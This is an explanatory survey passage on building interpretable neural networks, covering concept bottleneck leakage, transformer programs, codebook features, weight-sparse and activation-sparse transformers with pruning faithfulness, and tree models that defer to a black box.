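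Every score is on the correct side of 0.5, so a check of the concepts would find nothing wrong. Leakage also adds little to the loss. With the usual −ln p loss, lowering B's score from 0.95 to 0.85 raises the average loss on red-winged birds only from 0.05 to 0.11, while it lets the model separate two species that it would otherwise confuse.

After the cut-off, A and B look the same, so the best available rule is "if the wing is red, A". If the three species are equally common, this rule agrees with the model on two thirds of the birds. It also gets the effect of interventions wrong. If an expert looks at a photograph of B and confirms that the wing is red by setting the score to 1, the model changes its answer from B to A, whereas the rule predicts no change.

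Anita Mahinpei and co-authors showed in 2021 that learned concept scores leak information beyond the concepts themselves, and that natural remedies do not fully remove this leakage. A single score with 200 distinguishable levels could in principle identify every species in CUB-200 without the other 111 concepts.

The obvious fix is to use *hard* concepts, which pass on only 0 or 1. These are genuine logical atoms, and they remove the graded signal in the example. The detectors can still compute something other than what their names suggest. Koh and co-authors gave all birds of a species the same concept values, by majority vote over its photographs. A detector for "the belly is white" therefore scores well if it recognises the species and outputs its usual belly colour, even when a branch hides the belly. The rules would then wrongly describe the network as using the belly to identify the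 species, when it had recognised the species first and inferred the belly colour from that.

Hard concepts also reduce accuracy. Schwartz and colleagues measured this indirectly on CUB-200 by replacing the second step with a decision tree that tests at most eight hard concepts per bird and can send difficult birds to an unrestricted network. To match the accuracy of the baseline with *soft* (graded) concepts, the tree had to send 43% of the birds to the network. Leakage may explain part of the gap, but soft scores also carry legitimate information about a detector's certainty, and a tree with at most 256 endpoints for 200 species is much less flexible than a network with 60,000 parameters.

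### What the list leaves out

If two species have the same values for every concept on the list, no rule over hard concepts can separate them. Marton Havasi and co-authors proposed one solution in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022), a *side channel* of unnamed units that carry any other information the decision needs. The model is then less likely to encode that information in the concept scores. But it can also rely on the side channel instead of the concepts, so researchers need to measure how much each decision depends on the side channel.

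Language models make the problem worse, because no list of concepts covers everything that a next word can depend on. In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2025), Chung-En Sun and co-authors gave their text-generating model a layer of named concepts alongside an unnamed layer. A small classifier is trained to detect the named concepts in the unnamed layer, while the model is trained to make that classifier fail. This should keep a concept such as "negative sentiment" in the named layer and make it easier to control. It doesn't make the unnamed layer readable, and most of the model's information about grammar and facts presumably has to pass through that layer. A list of concepts taken from a sparse autoencoder could be longer, but it would be unstable because that method is unstable.

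A concept bottleneck thus fixes the vocabulary of the last step and moves the mismatch into the detectors. In the experiment by Schwartz and colleagues, an image network called Inception v3 estimates the concepts. The version that predicts species directly has 22.2 million parameters, and the concept version has the same basic design. Written as flat rules, the tree has a size of at most 256 × 8 = 2,048, but defining its atoms takes millions of weights. That may be acceptable to someone who can check the atoms by looking at the bird, but such a check isn't possible for a task without named concepts.

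### Networks that print as programs

Another approach is to build a network from separable parts and name them later. *Learning Transformer Programs* (2023), by Dan Friedman, Alexander Wettig and Danqi Chen, takes this furthest. Its transformers store information in separate variables, each with a fixed list of possible values. An attention head reads one variable at the current token and uses a table to find which value to look for in a variable at the other tokens. It then selects a single token and copies a variable from it. Training starts with a softened version of these choices and gradually makes them definite. A converter then writes the trained network as a Python program.

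A single attention head can output the next item in a list of eight. It reads the current position, looks up the next one in a table ("at 1, attend to 2; at 2, attend to 3", and so on) and copies the item there. The printed table is the computation the network performs, so mechanism faithfulness holds by construction.

Friedman and his co-authors report that their models performed about as well as standard transformers of comparable size on test problems that included sorting, bracket matching and labelling names in text. These problems are small, but the programs can still be long. A module that combines two variables with 50 values each needs a table with up to 2,500 entries. The values of learned variables in these tables also have no names and need not match human concepts, so a line such as "if variable 3 is 17, set variable 5 to 22" is faithful but tells a reader very little.

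*Codebook features*, which Alex Tamkin, Mohammad Taufeeque and Noah Goodman introduced in 2023, restrict an ordinary network less severely. At certain points, the network replaces its activations with the sum of a few vectors, called codes, from a learned list, the codebook. This resembles a sparse autoencoder, but a code is either chosen or not and has no strength, so "code 17 is chosen" is exactly an atom. The network has to keep working with the replaced activations, so the description leaves out no reconstruction error.

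A layer's choice of eight codes from a list of 10,000 carries about 91 bits, while 768 activations at 16 bits each take up 12,288. Tamkin and his co-authors found that networks could adapt to this restriction with only a modest loss of performance, and that some codes had clear meanings. Codebooks provide definite atoms for a description, but a code can still have a long definition, because earlier layers determine which codes are closest to the activations and nothing in the design makes that process easy to state in words.

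### Transformers with few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code while removing most of the connections between units. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Each unit is therefore connected to only a few others, which makes it difficult to spread a feature over many units.

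Gao and colleagues pruned such a model to find out how it does a task. They froze as many *nodes* (single units or channels) as possible at their average activation while keeping the task loss at 0.15 (a probability of about 86% for the right answer). Across 20 simple tasks, the remaining circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as circuits from dense models with the same loss on ordinary text.

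One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, and the circuit for it has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One unit is positive on either kind of opening mark, and another is positive on double marks and negative on single ones. An attention head uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second, which determines the closing mark. A person can write this as two rules whose steps match steps in the network. The circuit's main components have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, so Gao and colleagues are optimistic that someone could have found it without knowing the task.

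A second task is to decide whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. The model marks every opening bracket, averages the marks over the text so far and checks whether the average exceeds a threshold. For example, the threshold might be 0.2. At 8 tokens, a nested list with two opening brackets averages 0.25 and a flat list with one averages 0.125, so the model can distinguish them. But if the nested list grows to 20 tokens, its average falls to 0.1 and the model treats it as flat.

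Gao and colleagues predicted this failure from the circuit and confirmed it in the full model. They could also make the model close a flat list with two brackets by putting unmatched opening brackets in a comment before it. The failure on long lists also occurred in dense models of similar ability. Someone who saw only short examples would name the feature "nested list". Its actual definition, "opening brackets make up more than a certain share of the text", is still short and also predicts the mistakes. But it depends on a quantity, so yes/no atoms can express it only through a threshold.

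These cases are favourable because Gao and colleagues picked three circuits for their apparent simplicity and spent about a day of a researcher's time on each. The main components of the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and parts left out of the simplified account have another 1,217. On more complex tasks, concepts were still spread over several nodes that also had other functions.

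Sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times more computing power to train and run than dense models of comparable ability. Making a model of a given size sparser shrinks its circuits but worsens its predictions. Adding zero weights while keeping the number of non-zero ones fixed gives both smaller circuits and better predictions, but a full description must also include the position of each non-zero weight, which takes about 11 bits when one weight in 1,000 remains. Gao and colleagues could not keep their models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still lists this as a challenge. Gao and colleagues do not expect sparse models ever to match the efficiency of dense ones, and they acknowledge that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

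### Small circuits that misdescribe the model

A small circuit is useful only if the full model works the same way. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a replication on short stories, confirmed that sparse models usually have smaller circuits than dense ones, though on one of its three tasks this held for only two of the sparse models. It also found several ways pruning can mislead.

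In one test, the pruned model had to do a nonsense task, continuing with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with over 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 nodes for choosing the right pronoun. The full model surely has no mechanism for the nonsense task, so pruning can create behaviour the model never had when it is free to delete any of thousands of nodes.

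Even on sensible tasks, pruning changed what nodes did. One node was positive on male names in the original model and negative on female names in the pruned one. In another circuit, a head that originally attended to the name spread its attention evenly after pruning. The circuit still worked because the remaining nodes were active almost only on names. A ruleset based on these circuits would be correct for the pruned model but not for the original.

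The most worrying result came from sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the next word should be "him". All the sentences used for pruning had one male and one female name, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the pronoun of the opposite gender to the second name. The full model also did well when both names had the same gender, giving the right pronoun a probability of 81% on average. But of the 100 pruning runs, 77 reached the target loss, and many of those produced circuits that were almost always wrong on same-gender sentences.

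This evidence does not directly refute Gao and colleagues' results. The replication mostly set deleted nodes to zero instead of to their average, which gave smaller circuits and may have made them less faithful. With averages instead of zeros, the pronoun circuit had about 100 nodes, many more than one would hope for. The post criticizes the pruning method and leaves open whether sparse training is promising. A commenter suggested deleting random or deliberately unhelpful subsets of the unused nodes, so that a circuit couldn't depend on deletions whose effects happen to cancel out. The bracket circuit has stronger support because it predicted new errors in the unpruned model.

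### One weight at a time

Pruning also requires someone to choose a task first. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) asked whether single weights have short descriptions on all the text a model handles. They deleted a weight and found the places where the model's predictions changed most. They then had a language model write up to 100 short Python functions as candidate tests for such places. One function might check whether the previous token is a quotation mark and the current one is a word.

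They scored each test by restoring the weight only where the test holds. A good test is one where this recovers at least 75% of the lost performance, and restoring the weight only where the test fails recovers at most 25%. The test must also hold at no more than half of all positions, because a test that always holds would otherwise pass. The table shows the share of sampled non-zero weights with a test that passes on new text, and the share with a test that passes reliably over ten further samples.

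| Model | Passes on new text | Passes reliably |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code (from Gao and colleagues) | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, stories | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, stories | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M, dense | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The two story models have the same architecture, so sparsity probably explains the gap between them. Roughly a quarter of the most important weights in the sparse models pass reliably. Most non-zero weights still lack a dependable description, though a better search might find more.

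The passing tests are also weaker than rules because they specify when a weight matters but not what it does. Some are just lists of tokens, such as "200", "201" and "202". A long list counts as one description here but would add many atom occurrences to a ruleset. Sparse training therefore makes the vocabulary much easier to find but doesn't make the whole model readable.

### Limiting active units, and converting existing models

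In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) left the weights dense and limited how many units could be active. Their main model, trained on children's stories, has 8,192 units in each of its five MLP layers, and only eight per layer are active at each token. Given a short description of a unit, a language model predicted with 87% accuracy whether the unit was active. Its accuracy was 61% for a dense model with the same loss, and guessing would give 50%.

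They trained 35 models with different widths and numbers of active units, and the losses roughly followed

loss = 1.696 · M^(−0.038) · K^(−0.015),

where M is the width of the MLP layers relative to the rest of the model and K the number of active units. Going from 64 active units to eight raises the loss by about 3%, and making the layers 2.3 times wider cancels this. That is an encouraging trade, but all the models were small. Compared with a fully dense model, the main model needed MLP layers eight times as wide for the same loss.

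For 14 of 15 further prompts, at most 50 units reproduced 95% or more of the probability the model gave its prediction. The median across the sample was 12 units. Each of these circuits explains a single prediction. Korznikov and colleagues found them by setting all other units to zero, so the doubts about pruning apply here too.

The model may be most useful for testing other methods, because its active units are known and researchers can check whether those methods recover them. A sparse autoencoder trained on one layer found directions with an average cosine similarity of only 0.47 to the true ones, while a transcoder reached 0.71. When Korznikov and colleagues trained a dense layer to imitate the sparse one, each dense unit mixed about 150 of the original units. At least in this case, a dense layer with confusing units had a more readable description of much the same function, and the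 standard tool recovered that description only partly.

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, start from an existing model instead of training a new one. They approximate a weight matrix W by a product AB of two matrices that are mostly zeros. Each column of A and the matching row of B form a new unit that reads from a few channels and writes to a few others. At matched accuracy, circuits made of these units had fewer connections than circuits made of transcoder latents, and fitting the units took less than 1% of the data used for transcoders.

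The method works on models as large as Qwen3.5-27B, where Yan and colleagues replaced a single matrix. In GPT-2 small, they replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices, after some further training. The method is therefore much more practical than sparse training. But each new unit still reads the dense model's channels, each of which may mix many features. A rule about such a unit is short only if someone can define its channels briefly.

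### Rules where they fit, a black box elsewhere

A *partially interpretable model* applies rules to the inputs they suit and *defers* the rest to a black box. Schwartz and colleagues build such models from decision trees. Each endpoint of the tree answers "yes", answers "no" or defers. The share of inputs that the tree answers itself is its *coverage*, and training minimises

error rate + λ · share of inputs deferred,

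where a higher λ makes deferring more expensive. Suppose 100 training examples reach an endpoint, the more common answer is wrong for 30 of them and the black box is wrong for 10. With λ = 0.15, deferring costs 10 + 15 = 25, which is less than 30, so the tree defers. With λ = 0.25 it costs 35, so the tree answers.

The simplest method grows an ordinary tree first and then decides which endpoints should defer to the black box. Schwartz and colleagues compared it with an exact search and with a method that takes the black box into account while growing the tree. Over 15 datasets, the average scores differed by at most 0.6 percentage points. A bound they proved helps to explain why the difference was so small. Suppose the ordinary tree is the best one that never defers, its error rate is R, and the black box is equally accurate everywhere. Then a more sophisticated tree can improve on it by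 at most R(1 − 2R) at any level of coverage. This limit is 8 percentage points when R is 10%, and it never exceeds 12.5 points for any R. When they made a black box that was accurate on only half of the inputs, the more sophisticated methods scored higher than the simple one.

The table gives results for the simple method on five of the datasets. Accuracy is that of the tree and the black box together.

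| Task | Black box alone | Medium coverage | Accuracy | High coverage | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam e-mail | 94.7% | 53.7% | 90.9% | 79.8% | 83.0% |
| Tic-tac-toe | 96.5% | 52.4% | 95.5% | 84.0% | 95.1% |
| Breast tumours | 95.9% | 49.1% | 96.5% | 88.3% | 95.9% |
| Diabetes | 76.0% | 55.2% | 76.6% | 89.0% | 74.7% |
| Heart disease | 81.5% | 48.1% | 75.9% | 85.2% | 72.2% |

By my calculation, the black boxes averaged 86.9% accuracy over the 15 datasets, and the simple method averaged 83.9% when its trees had to cover at least 75% of the training data. This is good evidence for Rudin's claim about tables with meaningful columns. However, the trees' full coverage on two datasets means little, because their accuracies of 93.1% and 93.9% are the same as always answering "no".

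The spam result shows how much depends on the atoms. Each numerical attribute became one yes/no atom, which recorded whether the value was above the median. At medium coverage, the tree must have been wrong on at least 7% of the e-mails it answered, because the black box's errors can't account for the remaining mistakes. In another experiment, the trees could choose their own thresholds, and accuracy averaged over all coverage levels was about 94%, compared with 87.5% for the median atoms. The trees were also tuned differently in the two experiments, but the thresholds probably explain much of the gain. In a task based on counting, even the exact search reached only 72.5%, and a counting atom might have made the rule short.

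In the bird experiment, the tree over hard concepts classifies 57% of the photographs while matching the accuracy of the soft bottleneck. It identifies a green kingfisher correctly but defers to the black box on a belted kingfisher after testing seven concepts, including whether the back is grey and the bill is shaped like a dagger. The path through the tree explains why it deferred, but not how the black box then recognised the bird.

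When the tree answers, its rules are the model's actual decision procedure, given the atom values. These rules describe the combined model rather than the black box, which might have answered differently on the same input. On deferred inputs, the mismatch is as large as before. The design's advantage is that users can tell from the coverage how often the tree defers, whereas they can't see leakage in a concept bottleneck. But coverage is an average, so it may not show who is affected. If a bank used such a model for loans, applicants with unusual finances might be deferred more often than anyone else, and so more often get a decision without a reason.
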